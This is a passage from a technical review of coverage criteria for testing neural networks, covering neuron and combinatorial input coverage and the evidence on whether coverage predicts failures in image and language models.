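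It is less clear whether coverage was responsible for DeepCT's success. A solver can coordinate all the pixel changes to produce one effect, while random noise changes each pixel in an arbitrary direction. A fairer comparison would have used the same solver with targets chosen without regard to coverage, or an ordinary adversarial attack allowed to change pixels by the same amount.

The results by layer also suggest another explanation. In the three-layer network, the averages imply that about 0.3% of the tests aimed at the first layer were adversarial, compared with about 5% of those added for the second and about half of those added for the third. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the answer, so forcing its neurons into an unfamiliar combination is likely to change the answer whether or not the tester counts combinations.

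Ma and colleagues suggest in the 2018 version that combinations of a few neurons may be enough to reveal many defects, as combinations of a few inputs are in conventional software. Their experiment can't show this, because it used only pairs. They leave to later work the effect of *t* and the problem that the solver may not handle networks of realistic size.

### Two latent spaces

Dola and colleagues describe both DeepCT, which combines neuron states, and their own Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), which combines input features, as counting *t*-way combinations in a latent space. DeepCT uses the latent space of the network under test, while IDC uses that of a separate model of the data, a variational autoencoder (VAE).

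Their description of neural networks supports the comparison. If you cut a network anywhere between its input and output, the activations at the cut are a list of numbers that represents the input, usually a much shorter list than its pixels. A VAE's encoder is also a neural network, and it produces a list of this kind. IDC could therefore be called white-box coverage of the encoder, which nobody intends to deploy.

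The best argument for formal unification is that white-box and black-box coverage would no longer need separate theories. A tester could switch from one to the other by changing only the model that supplies the coordinates.

### The common definition

None of these papers writes out a definition that covers both sides. The one that follows is a synthesis of their published definitions:

1. Choose a map that turns each input into *d* coordinates. The coordinates can be the activations of a layer, the latent coordinates from a VAE or the labels that a person gives to an image.
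2. Cut the range of each coordinate into *k* intervals.
3. Choose *t*, and list every set of *t* coordinates with every choice of one interval for each. Each entry in the list is a cell.
4. Count a cell as reached if at least one test falls into all *t* of its intervals.

The score is then

coverage = (cells that at least one test reaches) ÷ (C(*d*, *t*) × *k*ᵗ)

A layer of 100 neurons with two states each has 4,950 pairs of neurons, so it has 4,950 × 4 = 19,800 cells at *t* = 2. A latent space with six dimensions, each divided into five intervals, has 15 pairs of dimensions, so it has 15 × 25 = 375 cells.

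When named factors have unequal numbers of levels, as they often do, the tester multiplies the numbers of levels within each set of factors and adds up the products. This gives the 53 pairs for the pedestrian detector and the 57 for the Munich motorway. For a network with several layers, the tester can add up the cells of each layer, as DeepCT does. Its three-layer network has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, which gives 18,112 cells at *t* = 2.

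The definition can be applied to both the inputs and the neurons of the small network in Sun and colleagues' worked example, which has the test inputs (0.1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0.5). For input coverage, the coordinates *x* and *y* are divided at 0.05 and just below zero, respectively. With *t* = 2 there are four cells, and the tests cover two of them because the first and third fall into the same cell. For white-box coverage, each of the three first-layer neurons is either inactive or active. Again with *t* = 2, the three pairs of neurons have four cells each, and the tests cover eight of the 12. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is already 100%, but no test activates a₁ and a₂ together. Adding the input (1, −1) covers that combination and a missing input cell, which raises both input and white-box coverage to 75%.

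### Familiar criteria as special cases

Several criteria follow from particular choices of coordinates, intervals and *t*:

| Criterion | Coordinates | Intervals | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*-way coverage of named factors | labels from a person | the levels of each factor | any |
| *k*-multisection coverage | neurons | *k* equal sections of the training range | 1 |
| Dense coverage | neurons in a layer | 2, cut at zero | any |
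| Manifold Combination Coverage | latent dimensions | *k*, equally likely | *d* |
| IDC | latent dimensions without noise | *k*, equally likely | any |

With *t* = 1, there are *d* sets of one coordinate each, so there are *d* × *k* cells. This is the denominator of *k*-multisection coverage, where *d* is the number of neurons. With *k* = 2, there are C(*d*, *t*) × 2ᵗ cells, as in dense coverage. With *t* = *d*, the only set contains every coordinate, so there are *k*ᵈ cells, as in Manifold Combination Coverage.

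Neuron coverage needs a small adjustment to fit this definition because it uses *t* = 1 and two intervals but counts only the "active" half of the cells. Suppose a test suite activates 40 of 100 neurons and leaves every neuron inactive in at least one test. Neuron coverage is 40%, but dense coverage at *t* = 1 is 140/200, or 70%. Neuron coverage counts a neuron as fully covered if it is active in every test, even though no test runs the network with that neuron inactive.

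Boundary coverage also counts only some of the cells. A neuron's training range is divided into *k* sections, and Ma and colleagues add two corner-case regions, one below the range and one above it, for a total of *k* + 2 intervals. Of these, *k*-multisection coverage counts the inner *k*, boundary coverage counts the outer two, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the top one.

IDC filters the tests and the cells, while DeepCT has no comparable filter. In one experiment, Dola and colleagues used five latent dimensions, ten intervals and *t* = 3, which gives 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 cells. With other settings, the filter can leave fewer cells than the formula gives.

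A variant can also restrict which coordinates it combines. Path-driven coverage, which Ren and colleagues review, combines one neuron from each of several consecutive layers instead of several neurons from one layer. In DeepCT's network, paths through all three hidden layers would give 64 × 32 × 64 × 2³ cells, or just over a million.

### Criteria that do not count cells

Ren and colleagues define neuron coverage in general terms, using units and a scoring rule. Their definition is broader in one respect, because the rule need not count cells. Dense coverage fits it if each unit is a set of *t* neurons and the rule gives the share of that set's combinations that appear. NeuraL Coverage (NLC) also fits, with a layer as the unit and a sum of covariances as the rule.

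Neither NLC nor sign-sign coverage fits the cell-counting definition. NLC uses the covariance of activations over a whole suite, and a single test cannot reach a cell because it has no covariance. Sign-sign coverage needs two tests together to show that a change in one neuron's sign affects another neuron. Sun and colleagues treat earlier neuron criteria as special cases of their family of criteria, but that family does not include input coverage.

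A raw surprise score is a single number without intervals, so it has no cells to count. Once a tester divides the scores into buckets, they become the simplest case of the common definition, with one coordinate and *t* = 1. The clusters in TensorFuzz do not fit the definition, because a tester cannot list them before running the tests.

The cell-counting definition is narrower than that of Ren and colleagues, who allow any rule, including one whose score falls when the tester adds a test. But a count of cells from a fixed list always meets the three requirements for a coverage criterion.

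### Comparing like with like

The common definition can also expose unfair comparisons. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST and cut each dimension into three, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 cells for Manifold Combination Coverage. They then measured a larger collection of handwritten digits, with 28,000 images of each digit:

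| Criterion | One digit at a time | All ten digits | Association with the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Combination Coverage | 14% to 30% | 84% | 0.83 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.5% to 7% | 15% | 0.42 |
| Neuron coverage | 73% | 73% | 0.13 |

The last column shows how closely the covered items correspond to particular digits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Neuron coverage could not distinguish a test suite containing only zeros from one containing all ten digits, which is a serious defect in a measure of variety.

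But Byun and Rayadurgam changed several things at once. Their input measure combines eight coordinates at a time, while both neuron measures look at one neuron at a time. A cell that fixes eight coordinates is narrow and will tend to contain images of a single digit, whichever model supplies the coordinates. To test whether the latent space itself is better, they would have needed to compare it with a layer of neurons at the same *k* and *t*. They mention that a *t*-way version of their criterion is possible, which for *t* = 2 would have 28 × 9 = 252 cells.

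The experiments on IDC have a similar weakness. None of the six white-box criteria in the comparison combines neurons as IDC combines latent dimensions, and Dola and colleagues did not include DeepCT, the closest white-box counterpart to IDC. They also call *t* = 1 with two intervals a trivial setting for IDC, because even the smallest sample would reach full coverage. Neuron coverage uses the same setting, except that it counts only active neurons.

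### Weighing the cells

A single score over the cells of both measures can hide poor input coverage. In the example with 100 neurons and six latent dimensions, the combined list has 20,175 cells, and fewer than 2% of them concern the inputs. A test suite could miss half of the input cells and its score would drop by less than one percentage point.

Averaging the two percentages would avoid this, but would make each input cell count as much as 53 neuron cells. If the tester cuts the latent dimensions into ten intervals instead of five, there are 1,500 input cells, and each counts as much as 13 neuron cells. Nothing about the network or its inputs has changed, so these weights reflect only the settings.

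The percentages are not comparable either, so 60% on the neuron side means something quite different from 60% on the input side. Kuhn and colleagues point out that when every variable has *v* values, a single test covers 1/*v*ᵗ of the combinations. In the example, one image therefore covers 25% of the combinations on the neuron side and 4% on the input side.

The formula lets the tester choose weights. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an extension by Cheng and colleagues that gives each class of input a weight for its importance and requires at least that many images in the corresponding region. An engineer can justify these weights by how common or dangerous a condition is. A weight for "neuron 12 active, neuron 40 inactive" would be much harder to justify, because nobody knows in advance what that combination means for a pedestrian.

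Choosing *t* is also a problem because the evidence for small values comes from factors that a tester can set independently, whereas the states of neurons depend on the input. If 64 neurons were independent switches, ten tests would be enough to cover every pair of states. DeepCT generated an average of 8,032 tests for its three-layer network and still missed about 2% of the pairs. Some of this gap comes from its search, which stays close to one image and targets one combination at a time. But even with a covering array for neurons, a tester would still have to find images that produce the patterns it lists.

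### Linking the two sets of cells

The common definition also does not connect the two lists of cells. A tester who adds an image to fill the cell for snow at night cannot tell from the formula which neuron cells the image will reach, because that depends on what the network has learned. Dola and colleagues give the example of three networks trained on the same images from a car's camera, one to predict collisions, another to steer and a third to detect pedestrians. Each learns a different representation, so a test suite with one input score could have three different white-box scores on the three networks.

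One way to connect the two measures would be to put both kinds of coordinate in the same list before forming combinations. With 100 neurons and six latent dimensions, this adds 6,000 mixed cells at *t* = 2, such as "dimension 3 in interval 5, neuron 12 inactive". In the pedestrian detector, a mixed cell could combine snow with an inactive neuron. If that neuron is active in every snowy test, the cell stays empty, and the tester learns that the suite has no example of the network handling snow while the neuron is inactive.

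Such cells would combine the two measures instead of applying the same formula to each separately. But an empty cell is ambiguous, because the neuron may respond to snow itself, in which case no snowy image can leave it inactive, or the suite may contain too few kinds of snowy scene. DeepCT and IDC count no mixed cells, so their experiments don't show whether filling them would reveal more faults.

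## The argument that coverage does not predict failures

Sceptics argue that neuron coverage is a poor guide to which test suites find failures, and that any framework built on it will have the same defect. A single definition can count both combinations of neurons and combinations of weather and distance, but the two counts may not be equally useful. If the car maker added neuron coverage to its input coverage score, it might choose a test suite whose extra points are unrelated to the pedestrians its detector misses.

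Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from experiments that compare a test suite's coverage with the number of wrong answers the network gives on it. These comparisons are easy to get wrong because a larger suite tends to have both higher coverage and more wrong answers.

### Early experiments

Much of the early evidence that higher white-box coverage exposes more errors came from adding adversarial examples to a test suite, as in *DeepGauge*. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space that the criteria divide up, so a program that searches for them will find some whichever part it explores. The errors that seemed to show the value of high coverage were probably found because the programs were searching for adversarial examples, rather than because coverage was higher.

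*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), which summarizes the early criticism, reports that a test suite's white-box coverage showed no correlation with the number of ordinary images in the suite that a network got wrong.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, made the comparison that the *DeepGauge* experiment lacked. They started with 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, which gave one network a *k*-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%, so having more images was enough to explain the increase.

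Their main study compared suites of equal size on nine pairs of network and data set, including photographs, road scenes and recordings of spoken words. For each pair, they made 500 suites per attack method by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. If coverage tracked errors, suites with more adversarial inputs should have had higher coverage. *k*-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs in only one of 29 combinations of network, data and attack, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the five neuron criteria, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five combinations and a negative one in three.

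This is much better evidence than a comparison of suites of different sizes, though the design may still understate the effect. A suite with equal parts ordinary and adversarial images may be more varied than a suite with only one kind. Coverage would then be highest for the evenly mixed suites, and the correlation would be low even if adversarial images reached new states.

The likelihood version of surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairs. But these correlations depended on the upper limit for surprise. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to leave out the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlations for handwritten digits fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For one CIFAR-10 network, they fell from 0.54–0.71 to below −0.8. Two testers with different limits could draw opposite conclusions from the same images.

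Another hope was that testing and retraining a network until coverage was high would make it more robust, meaning less easily fooled by small changes to its inputs. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined 100 networks with 25 measures of coverage, robustness, and attack and defence, and found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. According to the 2022 summary, the coverage measures correlated with one another, so a test suite that scores well on several of them has not passed several independent checks.

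### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined what happens when a tester makes neuron coverage the goal. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer's neurons, and varied the term's weight between 0 and 100,000. They produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that read digits, classify photographs or steer cars.

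They then checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage exposed more errors. They tested 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with errors in only two cases, and a negative correlation in 33. As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%.

The results of Harel-Canada and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects found. The drop from 65% to 35% is a good reason not to use coverage as a target, but it is weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing suites, because a search with two aims will usually do worse on the first as the second gains weight. At the three thresholds above zero, the average correlations were between −0.08 and 0.09, which suggests no consistent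 relationship in either direction.

The images also tended to become less realistic. One of the two measures of realism compares how a separate, well-trained network represents the generated images and the originals. On average, the distance between these representations grew with neuron coverage for both attacks and at every threshold.

Raising coverage can also push a network towards one answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 images of handwritten digits, 30 of each digit, that a network had read correctly, and altered them until neuron coverage was about 40% higher. The network then read 45% of the altered images as an 8. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making an image look like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. The bias was severe in this case, but across all their test suites, higher coverage was associated with slightly more balanced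 answers on average.

They also checked suites from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar program for driving networks. None of the DeepXplore correlations was strong enough to support neuron coverage. Many of the generated road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. Nobody could tell from such an image which way to steer, so a failure on it is meaningless. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

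Coverage-guided searches may still find defects that other methods miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats and extends a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues. It confirms that coverage-guided searches find fewer defects than ordinary attacks, which change an image in whatever direction most increases the network's error. But retraining a network on images from ordinary attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided searches had found.

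In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) added coverage to training by rewarding a network for using each neuron's range evenly, then attacked the network. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training classified 13% of the images correctly under a strong attack. Coverage training raised this to 28%, but training on attacked images raised it to 71%. When they added a coverage term to the attack, the ordinary network classified 79% correctly instead of 13%. This fits the finding by Harel-Canada and colleagues that searching for coverage hinders the search for errors.

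### Ren and colleagues' experiments on language models

Most of these experiments used images. Ren and colleagues asked in 2026 whether white-box coverage works any better for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They tested models that mainly analyse text, such as BERT (110 million parameters); models that generate text, such as LLaMA (7 billion); and T5 (220 million), which has separate parts for processing input and generating output. Four of the six tasks involved classifying text, such as detecting whether two questions mean the same thing. The other two were translation and summarization.

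They used seven criteria: neuron coverage, *k*-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causal coverage, NLC, and a version of NLC that ignores tests that would lower the score. With three thresholds for neuron coverage and three values of *k*, there were 11 settings in total.

Their most important experiment separates the effect of an error from the effect of a changed input. They began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered copies that the model still got right or 5,000 that it got wrong. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" led the model to treat two different questions as equivalent. If coverage responds to errors, the copies that the model got wrong should raise it much more than the copies it got right.

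The table gives the average rise in coverage, in percentage points, first for the harmless changes and then for those that caused errors:

| Criterion | Models like LLaMA | Models like BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
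| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Across all 11 settings and three kinds of model, the texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones. Ren and colleagues also give this figure as 0.28, and the results they print average 0.23, but the conclusion is the same. Repeated sampling suggests that many of the small differences are real, but they are too small to help a tester, who could gain about 20 points of boundary coverage by adding typing errors that the model handles correctly.

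Neuron coverage was an exception in models like LLaMA, where errors raised it about twice as much as harmless changes did. NLC fell in all three kinds of model no matter which texts were added, which can happen because the score is based on variance.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all the words, or pieces of words, in a text, which may have hidden part of the effect. If one misspelling causes an unusual activation at a single position, averaging dilutes it. They averaged to get a stable measure without too much computation, and they suggest that later work try selecting particular positions or layers.

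Coverage was much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small sample, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected coverage to be highest for the real texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies. Coverage gave this order in 44 of 55 cases, counting each setting on each model as one case. These were 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarization. Boundary, strong activation and causal coverage gave the expected order every time. For LLaMA on the classification tasks, boundary coverage was 45% for the real texts, 36% for the larger set of copies and 26% for the smaller one.

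They also tested whether coverage responds to a mix of categories. Boundary coverage for LLaMA was 31.3% with 2,500 texts from one category. Adding 2,500 more from the same category raised it to only 32.7%, while adding 2,500 from another category instead raised it to 45%. Coverage ranked the three suites correctly in 30 of 33 cases. The comparison between the two larger suites is more informative, because 5,000 texts would usually score higher than 2,500 anyway.

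In the last experiment, they used coverage to guide the generation of tests. A program changed words in 1,000 starting texts, for example by substituting synonyms, and kept any altered text that raised coverage so that it could alter it further. Each method produced 10,000 texts for classification:

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
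| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone was almost useless, but the combination found 29% more errors than random changes did, a difference of 4.56 percentage points as a share of all generated texts. Coverage may not account for the whole increase. The guided program keeps altered texts and changes them again, so it can move further from the originals, and a text with several substitutions is more likely to confuse a model or to have changed meaning. A program that kept the same number of altered texts, chosen at random, would have been a fairer baseline.

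Ren and colleagues describe white-box coverage as helpful for assessing simple diversity but largely a placebo for revealing errors. Their results were similar for models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, though even the largest is small compared with today's leading models.

### Tests without known answers

All these studies assume that the tester knows the right answer for each test. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, point out that testers often don't. They used metamorphic testing, which checks whether a network's answers to related inputs agree as they should. For example, a pedestrian detector should give the same answer for a photograph and a slightly brighter copy of it.

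Zhou and colleagues found in a correlation analysis that some white-box criteria were useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is. But the same criteria were not robust enough in a second analysis, which tested their invariability. These results give some support to white-box coverage where labels are missing, but not enough for a tester to rely on the score.

### Coverage and fault detection

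Kim and colleagues question whether coverage should rise with the number of errors. In conventional software, a single test that triggers a failure usually covers less of the program than a large suite in which every test passes. Similarly, a suite of only extreme cases could expose many errors in a network while leaving most ordinary situations untested. Kim and colleagues criticize Yuan and colleagues for expecting a suite of adversarial images to score higher than an ordinary test set, but the same criticism applies to the experiments by Chen's and Ren's teams.

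Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer make a poor test suite. Kim and colleagues tested this with 101 mutants of CIFAR-10 networks, whose faults imitated common mistakes by developers. The original test images detected 44 mutants, and the altered images detected 46. They explain that the changes bring an image closer to the point where the network's answer would switch, so a small fault is more likely to change the answer.

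The altered images detected two more mutants than the originals, so they must have detected at least two that the originals missed. This disproves the assumption, though a difference of two doesn't show that altered images are generally better. It also shows that a suite can be good at finding faults even if the original network gets every image in it right.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting failures instead of faults. Suppose one test suite for the pedestrian detector has 100 images of distant pedestrians in snow at night, and the detector misses all of them. Another has 100 varied scenes and produces five failures with four different causes. The first suite produces more failures, but engineers learn more from the second about what to repair. A good coverage criterion should give the second suite the higher score, but that would count against the criterion in an experiment that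 compares suites by their number of wrong answers.

This reply weakens the sceptics' case but gives no positive argument for neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues still hold that the main purpose of a coverage criterion is to ensure that tests detect most of the faults that matter. Defenders would therefore need to show that, among test suites of the same size, those with higher coverage find more distinct faults. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults and rarely found significant correlations.

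### Whether the objection applies to input coverage

Input coverage would do even worse than neuron coverage in an experiment like the one with misspelled texts. An adversarial version of a photograph of a distant pedestrian in snow at night shows the same distance, weather and time of day as the original, and so does a copy with harmless noise. Neither contains a new pair of levels, so neither would raise input coverage.

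Named factors cannot reveal a weakness to adversarial examples, so a tester who worries about attacks needs another method. But nobody can raise a score based on named factors by adding noise. The best argument against combining that score with neuron coverage is that noise could then raise the result. If half of the combined score came from boundary coverage, the harmless misspellings in Ren and colleagues' experiment would have raised it by about ten points without testing any new condition.

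Input coverage also has a mixed record of predicting failures. It beat random selection on only one of the three tasks in the nine-network comparison, and suites with higher coverage did not always detect more of Dola and colleagues' mutants. Kim and colleagues say that Input Distribution Coverage correlates strongly with fault detection, but that correlation came from suites that only grew.

Input coverage, however, has a justification that doesn't depend on predicting failures. People cross roads in snow at night, so the car maker has a reason to test the detector in those conditions even if it passes. An engineer has no comparable reason to reach the seventh section of neuron 12's range unless doing so makes failures easier to find. The sceptics' evidence therefore weakens the case for neuron coverage more than the case for covering a list of conditions that the detector has to handle.

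A single photograph of a pedestrian in snow at night covers the combination of snow and night, but the detector may get that photograph right by luck. Full coverage shows that the tester tried each listed condition, but not how reliable the detector is in any of them.

### What testers could use instead

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing coverage criteria by how they respond to test suites that detect different numbers of real or artificial faults. No comprehensive collection of real neural network faults exists yet, so they suggest using mutants for now. A tester could also skip coverage and add tests until the suite detects enough mutants.

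*Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) describes mutation testing as often requiring too much computation to be practical, even for conventional software. For neural networks, a fault in the training data or settings takes effect only through training, so each such mutant must be trained separately. Mutants can also be too easy to detect, as Dola and colleagues found with their left-leaning digits, so a test set may get a perfect score despite having an obvious gap.

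Testers who mainly want to find failures could start with the inputs on which the network has the lowest confidence. This method did best in the nine-network comparison, but it works badly for mistakes made with high confidence. If the detector confidently labels a worker in high-visibility clothing as a traffic cone, that image will come last in the queue.

Another option is to sample test images at random from the conditions in which people will use the system. Unlike coverage, this gives an estimate of how often the system will fail. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent scenes would be

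0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the detector handles 3,000 random scenes without a mistake, the car maker can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes. This conclusion holds only if the sample matches real use and somebody has checked every answer.

Random sampling is weakest for rare conditions. If one scene in 1,000 contains a distant pedestrian in snow at night, the sample will include about three such scenes. A detector that fails on half of such scenes would still get all three right one time in eight. The car maker would have to collect more of these scenes deliberately, which requires a list of the conditions that matter.

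## Whether tests that cover the inputs also cover the neurons

If the car maker needs a list of conditions anyway, its engineers could measure input coverage alone, provided that tests covering the list also cover the network's neurons. Testers of conventional software can do something close to this, because under some conditions a test suite with enough input coverage is guaranteed to reach every branch of the program.

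### The branch coverage condition

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2015), in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations*, connected the combinations in a test suite, which a tester can count without running the program, with the branches that the program takes when it runs. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, gives the condition as a single inequality. The tests achieve 100% branch coverage if

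Mₜ + Bₜ > 1

The tests contain some share of the value combinations of each set of *t* input variables, and Mₜ is the lowest of these shares. The program takes each branch for some share of the value combinations of that branch's *t* variables, and Bₜ is the lowest of these shares.

The proof is by counting. Suppose a branch depends on two variables with two values each, so there are four combinations. If two of the four trigger the branch and the tests contain three, at least one test must trigger it, because the tests leave out only one combination. In general, the tests leave out at most a share 1 − Mₜ of the combinations, so they must trigger any branch that is triggered by a larger share than that.

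The standard example of four tests on four two-valued variables, which covers 19 of 24 pairs of values, shows why Mₜ has to be the lowest share. The tests are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The second and third variables are always equal, so the tests contain only two of their four combinations and M₂ is 0.5. A branch that runs when these two variables differ also has a share of 0.5. The sum is exactly 1, but it must be greater than 1 to guarantee that a test reaches the branch, and none of the four does. A tester who used the overall coverage of 79% would have got 1.29 and wrongly concluded that the tests reach the branch. Kuhn's slides describe Mₜ loosely as the proportion of combinations covered. In *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) also call the minimum particularly important, since a low value means that the tests cover at least one set of variables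 badly.

With full *t*-way coverage, Mₜ is 1, and the condition holds for any branch that some combination triggers, however rarely the branch runs. A covering array of strength *t* therefore reaches every branch that depends on at most *t* variables. Partial coverage can be enough for branches that are easier to trigger. If the tests miss at most one of the eight combinations for every set of three on-off variables, M₃ is at least 7/8, and the tests reach every branch that at least two of the eight trigger. Accepting partial coverage could greatly reduce the number of tests, because the last few combinations take many tests to cover. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, reports that 33 tests cover all three-way combinations of 30 on-off variables, while 18 cover about 95% of them.

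A branch can even mention more than *t* variables. One of Kuhn's examples is a rule that authorizes an employee who is 18 or older and has first aid training, an emergency medical certificate or a medical degree. The rule mentions five attributes, but three are always enough to satisfy it, for example being an employee, being 18 or older and having a medical degree. One is enough for a refusal, for example not being an employee. Tests that cover all triples will therefore produce both outcomes.

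The guarantee assumes that when the program reaches the branch, the variables still have the values the tester gave them. For a nested branch, this includes the variables in the outer conditions.

Small values of *t* are enough to find most faults in ordinary programs. A plausible explanation is that most branches in these programs are simple. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, compared 7,685 expressions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software with records of failures. The number of variables per expression was distributed much like the number of factors per fault in untested software. This explanation gives reason to doubt that small values of *t* are also enough for neural networks, whose behaviour doesn't come from hand-written "if" statements.

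The guarantee works in only one direction. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that tests can follow every path through a program without trying every combination of inputs.

### Neurons that depend on every input

A line of code usually depends on a few variables, but a neuron in a fully connected layer adds up everything the layer before it produces. A small case is enough to break the guarantee. Take three factors that are each 0 or 1, and a neuron that fires only when their sum exceeds 2.5:

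activation = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

Two test suites, scored on the 12 pairs of levels, give opposite results:

| Tests | Pairs of levels covered | Sums | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 12 of 12 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | never fires |
| 000, 111 | 6 of 12 | 0, 3 | off, then on |

Neither input coverage nor neuron coverage implies the other. The first suite is a perfect pairwise covering array but never activates the neuron. The second puts the neuron in both of its states with half the tests and half the input coverage.

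The branch coverage condition still holds here with *t* = 3, but covering all triples of three factors means running all eight inputs. In the worst case, covering a neuron that depends on every pixel of an image could require testing every possible image.

Some neurons with many inputs are easier to cover. If the neuron fired when the sum exceeded 1.5, any two factors with the value 1 would be enough, and a suite that covers every pair must contain such a test. As with the authorization rule, the strength needed depends on how many inputs the tester must fix to guarantee that the neuron fires, whatever the other inputs are. For a neuron that adds up 100 black-or-white pixels and fires when the sum exceeds 60.5, that number is 61. A covering array of strength 61 needs at least 2⁶¹ tests, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

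Even without the guarantee, the tests may still activate the neuron. If each of the 100 pixels were 0 or 1 at random, about 1.8% of images would activate it, and 200 random images would have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. The pixels of real photographs are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration. A large suite chosen for its input coverage will probably still activate many neurons, but the tester can't deduce from the input coverage which ones.

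Input coverage is even less closely connected to neuron coverage when the inputs are described by named factors, such as weather and distance. A branch depends on variables that the tester sets, whereas a neuron in the pedestrian detector responds to pixels, which the weather and the distance only partly determine. One photograph of a distant pedestrian in snow at night may fire a given neuron and another may not, although both have the same four levels. The combination of levels then doesn't determine whether the neuron fires, so Bₜ has no definite value. Even a suite with all 72 combinations wouldn't guarantee that a particular neuron fires.

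This also removes a useful check. In *Input Space Coverage Matters*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) suggest using the relationship between the two kinds of coverage to verify that a tester has described the inputs adequately. If tests that cover all pairs of input values fail to reach a branch in a conventional program, the branch may require particular values of three or more variables at once, or the tester may have left out a variable or a value. An inactive neuron in the detector could have either of these causes, or the photographs may not have contained the pixels needed to activate it.

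Kuhn regards neuron coverage as an indirect measure with an unclear relation to correct behaviour across the input space. Kuhn recommends measuring coverage of the input space directly, then checking that the system handles all of it. The three-factor example supports this criticism of neuron coverage, but it doesn't show that input coverage is the better measure, because the suite with perfect pairwise coverage would miss a fault that appears only at 111.

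### Small changes and equivalent networks

The two measures can also come apart because a neuron may react strongly to a change that no list of factors would register. If each input *i* changes by δᵢ, the neuron's sum changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight of a first-layer neuron is either 0.05 or −0.05, and every pixel changes by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the neuron's weighted sum. Each pixel adds 0.0025 to the sum, and together they add 1.96, which is easily enough to switch an idle neuron on. If the pixels change by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.07. Later layers can amplify the difference. In both cases the digit looks much the same to a person, and its factors have the same levels.

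A large change in the input can also leave a neuron's activation unchanged. The neuron in the three-factor example has the same activation for 000 and 011, although two of the three factors differ. A tester can therefore raise white-box coverage without raising input coverage, and vice versa.

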